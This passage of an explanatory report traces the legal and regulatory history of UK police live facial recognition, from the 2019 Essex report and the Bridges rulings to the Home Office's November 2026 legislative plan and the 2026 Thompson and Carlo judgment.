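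The government's best argument therefore rested on a court judgment that it knew was under appeal. The Court of Appeal largely overturned that judgment in August 2020.

### From the Ryder review to a promised law

In its 2019 report, the committee also recommended that the government commission an independent review of biometrics, publish a response, consult the public and then legislate. Similar steps followed, but the review came from outside government, and the consultation began more than six years after the report.

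In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, commissioned the barrister Matthew Ryder to lead that review. The Law Society Gazette reports that it did so after the committee had called for one. This shows the committee's influence on the review, but not the Essex report's. Ryder reported in 2022 that the law was "fragmented, confused and failing to keep pace". He recommended comprehensive legislation, a national regulator, and standards for accuracy and proportionality. Until the legislation passed, he wanted an immediate moratorium on public services using technology that identifies a person by comparing one face with many. Gikay cites this as a proposal for "blanket prohibition", but the Gazette describes it as temporary.

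According to Big Brother Watch, MPs and peers called for an "immediate stop" in October 2023, and a House of Lords committee asked for a legislative framework in January 2024. The group also lists motions against facial recognition in four English councils. These motions were symbolic, because none of the four councils controls its local police.

The Home Office opened a consultation on 4 December 2025. By then few people defended the existing law. The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, in a *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026), agreed that the law gave neither the police nor the public enough confidence. But Liberty complained that the government had not asked whether the police should use these technologies at all. Ministers announced 40 more LFR vans while the consultation was still open, and Big Brother Watch feared that expansion would go ahead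 whatever people said.

The Home Office promised in its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) to respond within 12 weeks, but it took nearly 38 weeks from the closing date, 12 February 2026. EconoTimes, in *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026), reports 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, which the department did not treat as representative of public opinion. The department also used a survey of 3,920 adults in England and Wales. Ministers accepted in the full response, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), that there was public support for a specific law, though people disagreed about what it should contain.

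### What the November 2026 plan would change

The government announced its plan on 4 November 2026. The Home Office, in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), promised a specific law under which police use must be "intelligence led and proportionate". A new watchdog would oversee police use and, in extreme cases, could seek an injunction to stop a force from using the technology. The police and private companies would each have their own statutory code of practice. Independent testers would have to check systems for bias by age, gender and race.

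The table compares the plan with what critics had wanted in 2019:

| Demand in 2019 | Who made it | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A specific law | Science and Technology Committee | Promised, but not yet before Parliament |
| A system of oversight | Science and Technology Committee | Promised, with few details of powers or funding |
| No deployment until concerns about accuracy and bias are resolved | Science and Technology Committee | Bias testing promised, but deployments continue |
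| No use or trials until the law is in place | Science and Technology Committee | Rejected |
| A permanent end to police use | Big Brother Watch | Rejected |

Ministers have now conceded much of what their predecessors denied about the law in 2020. The Home Office describes the existing rules as "a vast patchwork system", which is close to the critics' own words. But it still maintains that legal requirements are in place, and it has not accepted that the police lacked authority to use LFR in the meantime.

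The promised limits may turn out to be loose. The Home Office says that the police will use facial recognition only when officers believe that wanted people "could be present in an area", a condition that almost any busy high street would meet. The announcement also leaves open how serious an offence must be. Sarah Jones, the policing minister, offered one example in TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, saying she would not expect the police to use the technology to find someone with an unpaid parking fine. The announcement does not include Liberty's proposal that an independent body approve uses beforehand, whereas an injunction would come only after a force had broken the rules.

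William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, supported the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but listed what would go into the Act and what ministers would leave to the code among the unanswered questions. He also asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the watchdog would have enough resources. If the answers end up mostly in a code that the Home Office drafts, Parliament will have authorised LFR without deciding much about its use.

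The government intends to put the measures in its Police Reform Bill, which it had not introduced when Webster wrote on 17 November. At that pace, a moratorium imposed in July 2019 would have lasted more than seven years. The Met would have gone without LFR arrests, which now number nearly 1,000 a year, though it might have found some of those people by other means. Supporters of a moratorium can reply that Parliament would have moved faster if the police had been waiting for it. This is plausible, because ministers who could rely on existing powers had little reason to hurry, but it cannot be tested.

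Within weeks of the government's announcement, 100 Met officers were trying out another form of the technology, handheld facial recognition, which lets them check the identity of someone in front of them. Big Brother Watch (2026) responded on 20 November that the police must halt new deployments at least until Parliament had passed a law on "if, and how" they may use facial recognition. Five days later the Home Affairs Committee, in *New inquiry* (2026), announced an inquiry into police technology, including LFR, and the safeguards it needs. Written evidence is due by 3 February 2027.

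## What regulators and courts decided

While ministers and campaigners argued over whether LFR needed a new law, regulators and judges concluded that existing law allowed the police to use it, but only under conditions that forces had not always met.

### The ICO's conditions

The ICO began investigating the Met and South Wales Police in May 2018 (ICO, 2019). Its staff attended three of the six deployments that Fussey and Murray watched, and one in Cardiff. On 31 October 2019 it published its findings and the first formal opinion that the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, had issued under the Data Protection Act 2018. In *Live facial recognition technology*, Denham urged everyone working on LFR to stop and "take a breath".

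The Act gives extra protection against "sensitive processing", which includes using biometric data to identify someone uniquely. South Wales Police had argued in court that it processed personal data only of people on the watchlist, because it could not name anyone else. The ICO's *Information Commissioner's Opinion* (2019) disagreed, as the High Court had. Software cannot rule out a passer-by without first measuring their face, so LFR involves sensitive processing of everyone it scans, even if the system deletes the data moments later.

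Without consent, the police may scan people's faces only if it is "strictly necessary" for law enforcement. Denham thought passers-by could hardly ever give valid consent, so in practice forces had to pass this test. They had to show that the intrusion was proportionate and that less intrusive methods would not be enough. She thought a force was more likely to pass if it had intelligence that particular suspects would be in a particular place, and if it scanned there for a limited time. Looking for a terrorist suspect would be easier to justify than looking for known shoplifters. The same test applied to every image on the watchlist, which made long lists of people wanted for minor offences hard to defend.

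Denham also thought that evidence that LFR worked had to show a benefit to the public, such as the conviction of a serious offender. She did not think the ratio of correct to false matches or the number of arrests could settle the question. By that standard, neither the critics' 81 per cent figure nor the arrest totals that the Met now publishes are decisive.

The processing must also serve a substantial public interest, and the ICO thought public opinion was relevant to that. In its survey of 2,202 adults, 82 per cent found police use of LFR acceptable, and 58 per cent would accept being stopped because of a mistaken match. But the ICO noted that in the London survey cited in the Essex report, most black and Asian respondents were opposed.

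The opinion required forces to produce two documents. The first is a data protection impact assessment, which a force must complete or update before every deployment, setting out the risks to people's rights and how it will reduce them. The second is an "appropriate policy document", in which the force explains how it follows the data protection principles and how long it keeps the data. If a force cannot reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before going ahead. Denham also told forces to assess the effect on equality, because of the risk of racial and gender bias.

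Finally, she asked the government for a binding statutory code "at the earliest opportunity", mainly because the two forces applied the same law so differently. South Wales Police's watchlists included everyone on its wanted list, even people suspected of minor offences, and it took its cameras to big events because they were busy. The Met had chosen Romford because of its violent crime and drawn up its watchlist to match. If more forces adopted LFR on their own terms, people would find it even harder to predict how the police would use it. Seven years later, in November 2026, ministers promised a statutory code for the police.

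The ICO took no enforcement action against the Met or South Wales Police. The High Court had found the South Wales deployments lawful eight weeks earlier, and the ICO thought the Met had justified its deployments more clearly than South Wales Police had. It based that judgement largely on the Met's paperwork, which recorded 37 violent offences around Romford in four weeks. Fussey and Murray, who watched the Romford deployment in January 2019, saw more arrests of people who avoided the cameras than of people the cameras had flagged. The ICO did share their concern about signs. At Romford, the cameras captured people leaving the station before they could see a sign.

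The ICO's investigation report cites the Essex report once, in a list of five reports that raised concerns about bias. This is odd because the Essex study had not tested for bias. The ICO's opinion does not cite Fussey and Murray, and neither ICO document mentions their count of confirmed matches or their legal analysis.

### Why Ed Bridges lost in the High Court

Bridges said that South Wales Police had scanned his face twice in Cardiff, on a shopping street in December 2017 and at a protest outside a defence exhibition in March 2018. He filed his claim in October 2018, nine months before the Essex report came out. The High Court dismissed the claim on 4 September 2019.

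The judges agreed with Bridges that scanning his face interfered with his private life, if only for a moment. But they held that the police had a common-law power to do this, and that legislation (mainly the Data Protection Act), the surveillance camera code and the force's own policies controlled how they used that power. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2019) described this regime as "adequate".

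The judges also found both deployments proportionate. The police had used the cameras openly, for a few hours in a small area, and had not wrongly arrested anyone. The system would have discarded Bridges's data almost instantly, and no officer had spoken to him.

On equality, the judges saw no firm evidence that the software was biased, and they called the officer who checks each match "an important failsafe". They differed most from the Essex report on this second point, because the report had found officers' judgement of alerts unreliable.

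### What the Court of Appeal changed

Bridges appealed on five grounds and won on three. The Court of Appeal decided *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* on 11 August 2020. The main question was whether the rules limited police discretion clearly enough. By then both sides accepted that the police had the power to use LFR.

The judges started from the principle that a more intrusive measure needs more precise rules. They placed LFR between two earlier cases, one about keeping the DNA and fingerprints of people never convicted and the other, *Catt*, about a protest database. LFR was new and automated, used sensitive data, and scanned large numbers of people of no interest to the police. It therefore needed tighter rules than ordinary photographs or CCTV.

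The South Wales rules left officers too much choice over who went on a watchlist. Besides wanted and vulnerable people, one document allowed "persons where intelligence is required", which could mean anyone the police were interested in. The rules also contained almost nothing about where the cameras could go. The force's impact assessment only recorded that it had used LFR at all types of event, including concerts and events in indoor arenas. The rules did not require officers to have reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist would be at the chosen location.

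The Court of Appeal held that a force's own policies could count as law if the force published them and they limited officers' discretion enough. It did not say that Parliament had to act. It also rejected the idea that a trial deserved more leeway. The High Court had taken into account that South Wales Police might improve its policies as its trial went on, but the Court of Appeal held that an interference is either in accordance with the law or it is not. This also mattered for the Met, which had called its early deployments trials.

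Bridges also won on the data protection impact assessment as a result. The force had assumed that its use of LFR would comply with the right to privacy. Because that assumption was wrong, the assessment had not dealt properly with the risks. The judges rejected some wider criticisms of the assessment, noting that it did recognise that the cameras would scan large numbers of the public.

The third successful ground concerned the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies might discriminate. Bridges argued that the force had never found out whether the software was biased, without claiming that it was. A South Wales officer had analysed 82 correct alerts and 208 false ones, and found that about 98 per cent of the people in each group were white. The judges thought this proved little, because nobody knew the ethnicity of everyone who had walked past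 the cameras. If very few of them were black, for example, even a handful of false alerts could have meant a high error rate for black people.

The manufacturer had refused to release full details of the faces it used to train the software. The judges thought this might be commercially understandable but did not excuse the force from checking the software for bias. They also rejected the High Court's reliance on officers as a failsafe, partly because people make mistakes when identifying strangers. They hoped that every force planning to use LFR would do all it reasonably could to make sure its software was not biased. Mansfield's later tests for the Met and South Wales Police were checks of this kind.

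Bridges lost on proportionality. His lawyers argued that the High Court should have weighed the effect on everyone the cameras scanned, not just on him. The appeal judges replied that he had complained only about his own treatment on two occasions. They added that the effect on each of the others was just as negligible, and that weighing the combined effect was "not a question of simple multiplication". They accepted that a court might need to consider everyone affected if someone challenged a general policy.

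His other unsuccessful ground concerned the force's appropriate policy document. Both deployments took place before the 2018 Act came into force, and the ICO had considered the document just about sufficient. South Wales Police had since revised it to follow new ICO guidance, so the High Court had been entitled to leave the question open.

The court declared that the force had acted unlawfully but did not order it to stop using LFR, and Bridges agreed that a declaration was enough. The ICO (2020) called the judgment "a useful step" towards a clear legal framework.

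### How the Essex report's predictions fared

The Court of Appeal did not mention the Essex report, Fussey or Murray, either in its own reasoning or in its summary of the High Court's, but it ruled on questions very similar to those they had raised.

The report's main legal objection, that no statute expressly authorised LFR, did not succeed. The High Court held that common law powers were enough, and Bridges no longer disputed the point on appeal. Fussey and Murray had relied partly on cases about covert surveillance, but the Court of Appeal declined to apply one such case, partly because the police used the cameras openly.

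The court's ruling supported Fussey and Murray on foreseeability. They had criticised the Met for its vague watchlist criteria and for publishing so little guidance, and the court found a similar fault in South Wales. The Met's "wanted" category and South Wales Police's "intelligence" category both left officers to decide whom to look for. Their criticism matches the court's less closely on where the cameras could go. Fussey and Murray had mostly asked whether the Met's chosen times and places suited its aims, which is more a question of necessity than of clear rules.

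The court disagreed with the Essex report on necessity, at least for the two Cardiff deployments. The report had criticised the Met for giving little weight to passers-by who were not on the watchlist, whereas the judges thought the effect on each of them was negligible. But the appeal was a poor test of the report's prediction, because Bridges's lawyers did not argue that the police could have used a less intrusive method, which was one of the report's central complaints. The ICO tried to raise strict necessity in writing, but the judges ruled that it fell outside the appeal.

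A court did find police use of LFR unlawful, but for only one of the three reasons Fussey and Murray had given. The case concerned a different force, and the judges stressed that they were deciding about local use in South Wales. The Met's trials might well have failed over their watchlist criteria too, but no court ruled on them. Big Brother Watch's claim against the Met was on hold and seems never to have reached a judgment, since Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, counts a case decided in 2026 as only the second major challenge to police LFR in England and Wales.

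### What the university claimed

The University of Essex says Fussey's research was "instrumental" in the Court of Appeal's judgment. It made that claim in a case study for the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment that helps decide universities' funding and rewards influence outside academia. The university therefore had good reason to make the strongest case it could.

The University of Essex says in a case study that the research "directly shaped" several of Liberty's arguments, particularly the one about officers' discretion. As evidence, it cites a testimonial from Liberty's head of policy and campaigns but does not quote it. It also says that Liberty launched the case in 2019, but Bridges filed it in October 2018 and relied on privacy, data protection and equality law from the start. The research could still have helped Liberty sharpen its argument for the appeal. Liberty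 also contributed ideas to the research. Fussey and Murray recorded that it had raised similar concerns about the legal basis when they interviewed it.

The university also says that Fussey contributed to the Surveillance Camera Commissioner's submission to the Court of Appeal, at the commissioner's invitation. The University of Essex's *Report on the police use of facial recognition technology identifies significant concerns* describes the study's human rights analysis as "a central component" of that submission. The judgment shows little sign of this. The main argument it attributes to the commissioner is that the case concerned only local use and that local policies could count as law. The judges accepted that argument, but it fits poorly with the Essex report's concern about the lack of explicit legal authorisation.

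The submission could have influenced the judges' finding on the legal framework, since they may have read more in it than they recorded. But the case study also claims that the submission was reflected in the court's view of "deficiencies in police necessity calculations". The court made no such finding; it rejected the proportionality ground and declined to consider strict necessity.

The claim about the commissioner's guidance to police forces is stronger, but only for one of the two documents the university lists. The other, which the university dates to 2019, first appeared in October 2018, and the commissioner republished it unchanged the following March. The Essex report could not have shaped it, and cites it in support of its own argument. Fussey may have influenced it in other ways, as he had led the human rights part of the commissioner's national strategy since 2018. Any such influence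 would be a mixed achievement, because the Court of Appeal pointed out that this guidance did not specify what forces' policies should require about who could go on a watchlist or where cameras could go.

The university's evidence of influence on the 2020 guidance comes from Tony Porter, the commissioner who issued it. He told Fussey that "your work has had a significant influence on the national guidance" and that his insights were "strongly reflected in sections three, four, six and seven". Porter singled out Fussey's evidence on how officers authorise deployments and think about necessity.

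Porter was not a detached witness, as he had worked with Fussey for two years and was writing in support of the university's submission. Even so, he knew why he had written the guidance as he did, and his account is specific enough to check. It is the best evidence of direct influence in the case study, though Porter credits Fussey's work as a whole and not the report alone. The commissioner could advise the police but had no power to enforce his recommendations.

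The university also claims in its case study that the Met's legal mandate for its 2020 deployments "references and responds to" many of the report's points. If so, the Met took the study more seriously than it suggested in public. But the university neither quotes the mandate nor says what the Met changed as a result.

### The challenge to the Met's own policy

A court examined the Met's rules in 2026. Shaun Thompson, whom officers had stopped near London Bridge in February 2024, brought the case with Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch. According to the law firm CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, the system had mistaken Thompson for his brother, who was on the watchlist, and officers threatened to arrest Thompson when he refused to give his fingerprints.

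In August 2025 the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the regulator for equality law, said it considered the Met's policy unlawful and incompatible with the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) lists the commission as an intervener, meaning it could put arguments to the judges without being a party to the case.

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, Holgate and Farbey (2026) assessed the policy that the Met had adopted on 11 September 2024, seven months after officers stopped Thompson. The claimants argued, much as Bridges had, that the policy left officers too much discretion over when, where and against whom to use LFR.

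On 21 April 2026 the judges dismissed the claim. Local Government Lawyer reports that they rejected the argument about discretion and found the policy compatible with all three rights. They therefore disagreed with the equality regulator. The ruling also counts against the Essex report's view that the police probably needed explicit authority from Parliament, because the court accepted a policy that the Met had written itself.

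Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's commissioner, said the court had been clear that "our use of Live Facial Recognition is lawful". His claim goes further than the judgment, which upheld the policy and not everything officers do under it. According to Page, the case was about whether the policy was clear and foreseeable enough, and this narrow framing left other significant questions unanswered. One of them appears to be whether the Met's use of LFR is necessary in a democratic society, the test that Fussey and Murray thought the trials might fail.

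The ruling also left the argument over racial bias unsettled. The judges said that the claimants had "no more than faintly asserted" the risk of race discrimination, according to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. That remark describes how weakly the claimants argued the point, not whether the system treats everyone equally. Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*, reported on the day of the judgment that an appeal would follow.
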